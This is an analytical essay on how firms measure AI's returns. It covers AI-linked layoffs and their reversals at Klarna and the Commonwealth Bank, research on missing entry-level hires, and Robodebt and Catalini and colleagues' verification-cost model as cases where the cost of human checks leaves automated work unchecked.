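Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to Klarna's profit that year. Klarna had also largely stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left.

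In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had played too large a part in the company's decisions about customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again so that customers could always speak to a person, while its AI assistant continued to answer most routine queries.

Klarna's case fits the measurement argument unusually well because its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, identified the mistake. The company could publish the number of agents and the expected profit within weeks, but judging what customers thought of the service took much longer. Klarna was also preparing to go public, so it had more reason than most companies to advertise savings. One case does not show how often this happens, and Siemiatkowski was unusually willing to discuss both the savings and the problem.

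In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered all the relevant circumstances, and told the 45 employees that their jobs were not redundant.

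The bank recorded its overtime as an expense, so even a finance department that ignored soft savings could have found it. But someone had to compare the overtime with the wages the bank expected to save, and the union had a stronger reason to do that than the managers who had proposed the cut. Most American office workers have no union to make this comparison, so the reversals that reach the news are probably a small part of those that firms would make if someone checked. Successful layoffs also attract little attention, so a collection of failures can't show what share of AI layoffs fail.

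Even in customer service, where firms log every call, most managers have not laid off staff because of AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 leaders of service and support departments and found that 31% had dismissed frontline staff because of AI or planned to do so by the first quarter of 2027, while 85% were giving human agents additional responsibilities. If easily measured savings determined what firms did, one would expect more of them to replace staff.

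### Why leaving a post empty is the easiest saving

A firm can save wages without dismissing anyone. If an employee who costs $60,000 a year resigns and the firm does not replace them, payroll falls by the same amount as after a dismissal, but the firm pays no severance and has no layoff to announce.

In an office of a hundred people where ten leave each year, a manager can cut five posts in about six months by not replacing those who leave. Nobody has to decide that AI can do a particular person's job, and the manager can fill the vacancies later if the work piles up.

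Accountants treat cancelling a planned post differently from leaving an existing one vacant. If a firm planned to hire five graduates next year and decides not to, its payroll does not change, so there is no hard saving compared with this year's accounts. The firm saves money only against next year's budget, and a strict finance department may refuse to count that saving because managers could invent hiring plans and then cancel them. An approver who cares only about recorded expenses should therefore value leaving an existing post vacant more than cancelling an expansion.

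In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, describes how jobs disappear when a manager decides not to hire one quarter and then does the same again. He thinks this accounts for most of the white-collar jobs missing from the American economy.

Hiring freezes hurt young people most because they are the ones looking for their first job. This would happen even if AI were no better at entry-level work than at other work, so a shortage of jobs for young people is weak evidence that AI is replacing them, unless the shortage is worse in the occupations where people use AI most. When a firm freezes hiring, its accounts will not record the loss of future experts it might have trained.

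### The evidence on missing hires

Researchers have looked for this pattern in several ways. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that compared white-collar employment with its earlier trend. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare workers of the same age in different occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a government household survey. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also examines wages.

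*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) examines hiring in France. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports on a Canadian government study.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | American white-collar jobs with their 2005–2019 trend | 31.9 million jobs instead of 33.4 million |
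| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent American graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees | No significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026 |
| Edlich and Slok | 321 American occupations with more and less use of Claude | 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, no detectable effect on employment |
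| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people in French occupations more and less exposed to AI | Larger fall in exposed occupations since late 2022, no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian hiring in jobs more and less exposed to AI | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring |

The gap of 1.5 million white-collar jobs depends heavily on which years are used to set the trend. Levanon had earlier projected from 2015–2019, a period of steady growth, and found a gap of about 3 million. The November report started its trend in 2005, so it included the recession that began in 2007, which lowers the expected number of jobs. Its researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

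Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not need a long-run trend because they compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, ranking them by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

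Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, which is consistent with firms leaving posts empty.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and this finding is the most relevant to the measurement argument. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used Claude to assist their work. The researchers took these categories from Anthropic's classification of exchanges with Claude, which does not cover how people then use the answers.

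The comparison also doesn't show why firms automated those occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the checkable, process-intensive tasks that once justified hiring beginners. They found that employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach. If this explanation is right, firms would hire fewer beginners even with a perfect measure of the benefits of using AI to assist workers.

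It is not certain that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected that explanation in a critique of an earlier version of the study, which had reported a 16% decline. In the August version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the gap remains after the researchers exclude technology firms and account for remote work and occupations' sensitivity to interest rates. It has also kept widening since interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

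Fairlie and Wu's finding does not necessarily contradict theirs. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop disappears from the programming payroll but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, and still found no significant increase. If AI is keeping young Americans out of certain occupations, most of them seem to be finding something else to do, perhaps for less money. National unemployment was only 4% in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

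The results on pay are harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw changes in employment but not in base pay, whereas Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth and no change in employment. Edlich and Slok studied workers of all ages, and their data ended in 2025, so they could easily have missed a decline among people in their early twenties. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, attribute the slower wage growth to AI. If they are right, firms are saving money without replacing anyone, and the saving shows up in their accounts as clearly as one from leaving a post empty.

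The Canadian study found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else was holding back recruitment there. In France and in the American payroll records, hiring fell more in occupations with greater exposure. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, and unlikely that it had caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. None tested whether firms under greater pressure to report returns hired fewer people.

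### Replacing workers for very little gain

Automation can destroy jobs, but it can also create them by making production cheaper, which lets a firm lower its prices and sell more. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is good enough to replace workers but barely better or cheaper than they were. It doesn't produce enough extra output to create much demand for labour elsewhere.

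Suppose a firm has 100 employees who cost $60,000 each, and wages are its only cost. It automates the work of ten of them, passes on the whole saving in lower prices, and sells 2% more for each 1% fall in price. The effect on jobs depends on the cost of the software:

| | Cheap software | So-so software |
|---|---|---|
| Wages replaced | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Yearly cost of software | $120,000 | $570,000 |
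| Fall in the firm's costs | 8% | 0.5% |
| Rise in sales | 16% | 1% |
| Employees needed afterwards | 104 | 91 |

Both kinds of software replace ten people at first. With the cheap software, the firm sells so much more that it hires more people for the tasks it has not automated and ends up with slightly more employees than before. With the so-so software, it hires back only one person. If customers responded half as strongly to lower prices, even the cheap software would leave the firm with 97 employees, so a large saving does not guarantee that jobs return.

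Pressure to show measurable returns would prevent some so-so automation, because a finance department that can see how little the software saves should reject it. A saving of $30,000 on a cost of $570,000 is a return of about 5%, well below the 15% that many American companies demanded of factory machinery in the 1980s.

The demand for measurable returns would encourage so-so automation when the firm records most of the saving but few of the costs. Suppose an AI agent costs $20,000 a year and replaces a $60,000 clerk. The accounts show a saving of $40,000 and a return of 200%. But colleagues spend time correcting the agent's mistakes, and a few customers leave because of them. If this costs the firm $36,000 a year, the true saving is only $4,000.

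The firm might instead have given the clerk a $2,000 AI assistant that made the clerk's work worth $12,000 more, for a net gain of $10,000. If the accounts record none of the extra value, the assistant appears to lose $2,000. The finance department then picks the agent, the clerk loses the job, and the firm is $6,000 a year worse off than it would have been with the assistant. Klarna's chief executive described a mistake of roughly this kind, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate its cost.

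National statistics offer some evidence against widespread so-so automation in offices. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports Levanon's analysis of the main white-collar industries, which produce more than 40% of American output. Employment in these industries had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022, but their output had continued to grow. If firms had been replacing people with software that was barely worth adopting, output per worker could still have risen, but the software would have added little to total output.

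These figures cover whole industries and cannot show which firms used AI or what would have happened without it. Productivity may have grown because firms trained staff better, closed weak offices or sold more to existing customers. The statistics also record some harms poorly. For example, national output does not fall when a customer spends an extra half-hour trying to get past an AI agent.

### What a payroll can miss

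Most of the evidence on displacement comes from headcounts and wages. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, by the economist Joshua Gans, describes a way automation can change a job without changing its cost. Its model covers jobs in which workers enjoy part of their work and willingly spend unpaid time on it, and in which poor work on one task lowers the value of all the others.

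In Gans's model, a firm can pay for a complete job, with the time for each task agreed in advance, or it can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task and leave workers free to add more. Under the second kind of contract, an illustrator might do the required ten hours of drawing and then choose to draw for another five. Gans shows that if both kinds of contract can produce the same division of time, the firm pays the same wages under either, so it doesn't get the extra five hours at a discount.

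A firm can require a minimum number of hours, but it can't stop an illustrator who enjoys drawing from doing it for longer than the firm would like. Automating the drawing solves this problem. Gans calls this a containment motive for automation, and it operates alongside the usual motives of replacing labour and producing more. Salaried contracts that set out the whole job in enough detail remove this motive.

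Two firms can therefore have the same payroll and automate the same tasks with the same AI while their employees work different hours on different things. Someone who looked only at wages would conclude that automation had affected both equally. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Ranjit and colleagues found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity and happiness. However, Gans's paper is theoretical and does not estimate how common such jobs are.

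A finance department that relies on payroll can miss how automation changes the remaining work, and so can a researcher who uses payroll records to estimate how much work AI has displaced. The ADP data are excellent for tracking whether young people are getting jobs, but they contain little information about what people do once they have them.

### How much displacement measurement could explain

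There is no direct estimate of how many jobs firms have cut because saved wages are easier to report. The earlier illustration of a divided AI budget can at least show what such an estimate would require. In it, a firm's accounts record the full gain from replacement but only a share θ of the gain from augmentation. The share of replacement spending that exceeds the best amount is:

excess share = (1 − θ²)/2

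In this illustration, about 22% of replacement spending is excessive if the accounts record three-quarters of the gain from augmentation, and 37.5% is excessive if they record half. The excess cannot be more than 50% of replacement spending, because the best split already puts half of the budget into replacement.

Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Assume, generously, that AI really did replace all of those people, and that job losses were proportional to spending on replacement. Incomplete recording of the gain from augmentation would then account for about 31,000 of the lost jobs if firms recorded three-quarters of that gain, and about 53,000 if they recorded half. It would account for none if firms recorded all of the gain or if managers used their judgement to make up the difference.

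These figures illustrate the scale rather than estimate it, because nobody has measured θ and many of the announced cuts had other causes. The calculation also leaves out posts that firms never filled, which may well outnumber the layoffs. Even with quite poor accounts, measurement would explain a minority of the cuts attributed to AI, and those cuts made up only about a fifth of all the layoffs American employers announced.

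## What counted savings do to human oversight

A firm that automates a task has to decide whether anyone will check the results. If a lender pays someone $70,000 a year to review automated loan decisions, its accounts show the salary but not the bad loans the reviewer stops. A finance department that counts only recorded savings would therefore see a cost with no return.

Reviewers can also limit other savings. Suppose a lender's program decides 1,000 applications a day and its one reviewer can check 100. The lender can hire nine more reviewers, slow the program down, or let 900 decisions through unchecked. If its managers have promised the board a large saving, leaving those decisions unchecked is the easiest way to deliver it.

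### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's government made a similar choice in 2015, with a system far simpler than today's AI. Its Department of Human Services had long compared the income welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. When the two figures differed, a compliance officer could look at the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to reveal an overpayment.

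The new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering money from recipients. The scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which the officers would have needed 43 years to review at their usual pace. A Royal Commission into the scheme later described the reduction in human involvement as "critical to achieving the predicted savings", in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

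Recipients now had to explain each discrepancy themselves, online. If they did not respond, or if they confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread their income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student received benefits for 13 fortnights without earning anything, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the government appears to have overpaid the student for half the year, and the student gets a bill for money they don't owe.

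Officials had evidence that calculating debts by averaging would go wrong. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated this way differed from the amounts calculated by hand. Government lawyers had also warned that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention it. Checking was possible and affordable, since officials had already compared the two methods, but they went ahead despite the results.

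In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. The media described people who first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and reported a young man's suicide.

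The savings fell short as well. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries. Officials had also overestimated the number and size of the debts. The commission thought officers had probably already found most of the overpaid money in their yearly reviews. They had reviewed only a small share of the discrepancies because they had picked the ones worth pursuing.

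In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging, and it later agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists other costs, including A$971 million at government agencies and A$112 million in compensation. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt is strong evidence that a forecast saving can lead an organisation to remove human checks, and that the errors can harm people whose losses the forecast left out. It is weaker evidence about companies and AI. Welfare recipients could not switch to another provider, as a company's customers often can. The demand for savings was also not the only cause, since ministers had publicly promised to be tough on welfare and some officials misled Cabinet. And the software followed fixed rules, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls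 for automated decision-making review body* explains. An AI agent might notice that a payslip contradicts the average, but its own mistakes would be harder to predict.

More reviewers might not have stopped the scheme, because reviewers protect people only if someone acts on what they find. An appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but went on averaging other people's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, with considerable input from the department, and reported in 2017 that the system raised accurate debts.

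### A $2 contract review and a $90 check

Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* deals with a different problem, in which firms leave AI's work unchecked because checking costs more than they will pay. Its model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is higher for complex tasks and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The verification cost, which is what it costs a person to establish that the AI's output is right, is:

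verification cost = expert's wage × delay before errors show ÷ expert's experience

A fault in a program may show within a second, while a bad investment may take years to fail. Longer delays make oversight cost more because someone has to answer for the work until its errors appear. Experienced reviewers can reduce that cost because they can often tell in advance how something will turn out.

Suppose a company pays a lawyer $150 to review a contract, and an AI agent can do it for $2. If the delay scores 3 and the lawyer's experience scores 5, checking the agent's review costs $150 × 3 ÷ 5, or $90. The company will pay at most $40 for a check, so the agent's work goes unchecked. The company still uses the agent because it is $148 cheaper than the lawyer.

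The two costs divide all work into four zones. The table adds an invented economy of 100 tasks.

| Zone | Can AI do it for less than a person's wage? | Can people afford to check it? | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 35 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 15 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 15 |

The contract review is in the runaway risk zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. Here the gap is 70% minus 50%, or 20 percentage points. But AI does 35 of the 100 tasks unchecked, because 15 of the 50 that people can afford to check are tasks AI cannot do cheaply. If all 30 tasks AI cannot do cheaply were in the artisan zone, where people can afford to check them, the gap would shrink to 5 points and AI would still do 35 tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge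 that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks, but they use the gap as their main measure of danger.

Suppose the agent misses a serious problem in 5% of contracts, each missed problem causes $2,000 in losses, and a check would catch them all. Checking a contract is then worth 5% × $2,000, or $100. If the company bears 40% of the losses and its customers bear the rest, the check is worth only 40% × $100 to the company, which is why its limit is $40. If its finance department also ignores avoided losses because the accounts do not record them, the department will value the check at nothing.

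| Avoided losses that the company counts | Value of a check | Would it pay $90? | Would it pay $30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Its own | $40 | No | Yes |
| None | $0 | No | No |

A company that refuses to pay $30 for a check worth $40 to it loses $10 on every contract without knowing it. The argument about measurable returns explains only this kind of refusal. If the check costs $90, the company serves its own interest by refusing, at its customers' expense, and better accounts would not change its decision. Much of the unchecked work in the model would remain unchecked even if firms measured their own losses perfectly.

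### Whether checking is becoming scarcer

Catalini and colleagues expect people to become less able to check AI over time. People become experts partly by doing routine work, such as reading ordinary contracts, and AI is taking over that work. The authors call this the missing junior loop. In the simpler version of their model, experience eventually settles at:

experience = (time on routine work + time on practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades

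Suppose lawyers spend 40% of their time on routine reviews and 10% on training exercises, and lose 10% of their experience each year. Their experience settles at (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 0.1, or 5, the score in the contract example. If AI cuts routine reviews to 10% of their time, their experience falls to 2 and the cost of the check rises from $90 to $225. To keep their experience at 5, they would have to spend 40% of their time on exercises, which bring in no fees.

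The decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fits this account, but it will take years to know whether those occupations run short of experts. Some older evidence comes from surgery. Beane (2019), whose work Catalini and colleagues cite, found that trainee surgeons had to acquire essential skills through "shadow learning" when robots disrupted their normal training. This suggests that automation can get in the way of learning, and that some people will find another way to learn.

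AI might itself help to train experts. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), practising with AI could compress years of work experience into months, though the article cites no trial showing this. Catalini and colleagues point out that if a computer can simulate a task perfectly, AI can probably do the task. Simulated practice may therefore be least useful for the work that most needs human experts.

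The model may overstate the loss of experience because it assumes that people learn nothing from checking. In the model, a lawyer could correct an agent's reviews all day, see dozens of unusual contracts and gain no experience. In practice, people often learn by reading someone else's mistakes. If checking taught people even half as much as doing the work, the loss would be much smaller.

Experts may also train their own replacements, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. When a lawyer corrects an AI agent's review, the company can use the correction to improve the agent, which then needs less correcting. An expert who refuses to help gains little, because someone else with the same knowledge will take the money. AI developers do pay experts to grade and correct answers, but nobody has shown how quickly this makes the experts unnecessary. In the study of customer support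 workers by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the AI assistant helped beginners much more than it helped the best workers. That could mean the assistant passed on what the best workers knew, but it does not show that the company needed fewer of them.

The same corrections can make checking cheaper. With a list of the agent's last 1,000 mistakes, the next lawyer knows where to look, and Catalini and colleagues recommend that firms keep such records. What the firm pays for probably determines whether experts' knowledge does more to improve the agent or to help people check it.

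Finally, a firm that deploys AI bears only part of the risk. In the contract example, customers bear 60% of the losses. Checking also benefits other firms. If one company discovers that a popular agent overlooks penalty clauses, its competitors can use the discovery without paying for it, so each firm has a reason to leave the checking to others.

Robodebt is a clear case of an organisation pushing the cost of its errors onto other people. Some of the other examples that Catalini and colleagues give fit less well. One is Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued the homes it was buying, until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. Zillow had a strong reason to check those prices because it was spending its own money. Its failure suggests that firms can misjudge a risk even when they bear most of it.

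Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that AI now produces more code than reviewers can read line by line, and that companies often release it anyway. Murray gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with the Faros AI data on software teams, in which review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output.

### What follows from the model's definitions

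Catalini and colleagues do not fit their model to data. They use illustrative numbers in their charts and leave the full mathematics of several extensions for a later version. Their model shows how checking could fall behind AI, but it cannot show how far behind checking is now or how soon the gap will become dangerous.

The model also treats unchecked AI work as worthless. Only checked work adds to the economy's output. Unchecked work adds nothing even if all of it is right, and the part that departs from what people wanted uses up capital. The contract example shows why this is too harsh. Assume that the lawyer makes no mistakes and that the other figures are as before:

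| Who reviews the contract | Cost of the work | Average losses from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Agent, then a lawyer checks | $92 | $0 | $92 |
| Agent alone | $2 | $100 | $102 |

Running the agent unchecked has a total cost to all parties that is $10 more per contract than having a lawyer check its work, but $48 less than having the lawyer do the review. A model that treats the agent's reviews as worthless would leave out that $48 saving. The comparison depends on the loss from a missed problem. If that loss were $10,000, the unchecked agent would cost $502 in total, and the company should certainly not use it alone.

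Another part of the conclusion follows from how the model defines checking. Once a check becomes measurable, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, the kind of work AI can do. If a program that confirms whether every clause in a contract refers to the right schedule saves a lawyer 20 minutes, those minutes no longer count as human checking. Only the harder part of the lawyer's job does. Human checking will always look scarce if it is defined as whatever machines cannot yet check. But the conclusion doesn't rest on this definition alone, because the model also allows better tools to lower the verification cost by revealing errors sooner.

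The formula for verification cost may also overstate the cost of checking work when errors take years to show, because it multiplies the expert's wage by the delay before they do. If a partner in an investment firm spends 20 hours reviewing a company, the formula makes the review about eight times as expensive when the result becomes clear after eight years instead of one. The partner would need to be paid more for carrying the risk longer, but seldom eight times as much.

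How losing experts affects the cost of checking also depends on their pay. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' wages rise faster than their experience. If a checker with twice the experience earns four times the wage, each check costs twice as much. Losing experience would then make checking cheaper, the opposite of the effect in the missing junior loop. A shortage could still raise the pay of the remaining experts, but the model takes wages as given and does not establish which effect is larger.

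### Whether better tools make judgement more valuable

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have long been more optimistic about people's role. A 2017 University of Toronto news release, *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment*, reports their argument that AI would make people with good judgement more valuable, though they thought it too early to say whether there would be more or less work overall.

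In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) study tools that help people improve something step by step. These tools replace skill at carrying out an improvement. They always raise the value of noticing where an improvement is possible, which Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgement. If AI can redraft a clause in seconds, a lawyer who notices that a supplier could cancel at the worst moment can fix more contracts in a day. Other kinds of judgement may or may not become more valuable.

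Catalini and colleagues reply that AI will increasingly learn to judge for itself, and that applying good judgement takes time. A lawyer who can tell whether one agent's review is sound does not have time to assess the work of a hundred agents.

These positions are closer than they look, because an expert's hour can become more valuable while most AI work has no oversight. Suppose agents review 1,000 contracts, each with a 5% chance of a missed problem, which would cost $50,000 in ten of them and $2,000 in the rest. A check on one of the ten is worth $2,500, of which the company's 40% share is $1,000. On any other contract, the company's share is only $40. If a lawyer charges $90 per check, the company will pay for the ten and skip the other 990. The lawyer's judgement is then worth more per contract than before, as Agrawal and colleagues would expect, but 99% of the work goes unchecked,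 as Catalini and colleagues fear.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had already conceded part of this in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which showed that better predictions raise the value of some kinds of judgement and lower the value of others. It also showed that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Both groups rely on theoretical models, so their disagreement about how much judgement firms will pay for remains unresolved.

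### Making checks cheaper

AI can help people check its work. A program that marks the five riskiest clauses in a contract, and shows how similar clauses led to disputes, might let a lawyer do the $90 check for $30. The company would then pay for the check if it knew its own losses. Such a program augments the person who does the checking, and its benefit is as hard to record as that of any other assistance.

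A company can also automate the check by having a second AI do it for, say, $1. In the contract example, errors cost $100 per contract on average. If the second AI misses a fifth of them, that cost falls to $20. If it was trained much like the first and misses four-fifths, the cost falls only to $80, which is still a good return on a dollar. But the company may then cancel a $30 human check that would have caught every error, because its records already show a check on every contract. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots make AI checks far less reliable, but they do not estimate by how much.

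Human checks can also be poor, so keeping a reviewer on the payroll doesn't guarantee that many errors are caught. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a radiologist working with CheXpert, an AI system that assesses X-rays. When she and the software disagreed, she could only choose between its assessment and her own, although a discussion might have led to a third diagnosis. According to research by Athey and others that Catalini and colleagues cite, people also have less reason to find things out for themselves when an AI usually makes the decision.

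### Liability, insurance and legal duties

Liability can make firms willing to pay more for checking. If the company in the example had to compensate its customers in full, a check would be worth $100 to it, so it would pay $90 for one. Liability also turns some errors into recorded expenses, because a finance department that overlooks avoided losses will notice a bill for damages. Few other remedies address both causes of unchecked work, which are losses that fall on others and losses that nobody records.

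Legal liability works best when victims can tell who harmed them and the harm is large enough to be worth a claim. Robodebt's victims won a settlement, but 54% of those compensated got less than $300 each, according to Money magazine. Few of them could have afforded to sue alone for that amount. People may never find out that an AI wrongly rejected their loan application. A small firm that cannot pay a large claim also has less reason to prevent the harm that would lead to one.

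Insurance could help by replacing a rare loss with a regular bill. If an insurer charged the company $110 for each unchecked contract and $10 for each checked one, spending $90 to check a contract would save $100 in premiums. Even the strictest finance department would count the $10 difference as a hard saving. Catalini expects some AI vendors to sell such protection along with their software. According to Murray, Catalini also thinks profits will go to firms that can judge and cover these risks.

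Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and there is little history for an agent that its developer replaces every few months. Thousands of firms may also use the same model. If it overlooks a certain kind of clause, they could all make claims at once, the sort of risk insurers like least. Catalini and colleagues want governments to require firms to report incidents in a standard form, so that insurers have data for setting premiums. They also warn that a few large firms could dominate the market for insured AI work, since only they could afford the losses.

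When the law requires human oversight, companies must provide it even without a business case. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, including by overriding or stopping them. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems, but European companies do not have to comply yet. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Reviewing an ordinary commercial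 contract would probably not count as a high-risk use, and Robodebt's fixed rules might not have counted as AI.

Requiring a reviewer also does little to ensure that the reviewer can do the job well. An employee who approves 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If regulators ask only whether a person signed off on every decision, firms have a reason to make signing quick. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Wu (2025) on a similar problem, where companies that had to pass a specific test, such as one with a crash-test dummy, often designed for the test rather than for general safety. Regulators could instead plant known errors among the decisions and measure how many the reviewers catch. This would also give finance departments a measure of the reviewers' work.

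The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions, and that departments publish the rules their systems follow. It also wanted officials to write down the assumptions behind the savings they forecast from such schemes, and to give the finance department the evidence to test them. If officials had done this in 2015, the finance department could have asked how much of the forecast A$1.7 billion depended on a method that gave a different answer from a hand calculation 95% of the time.
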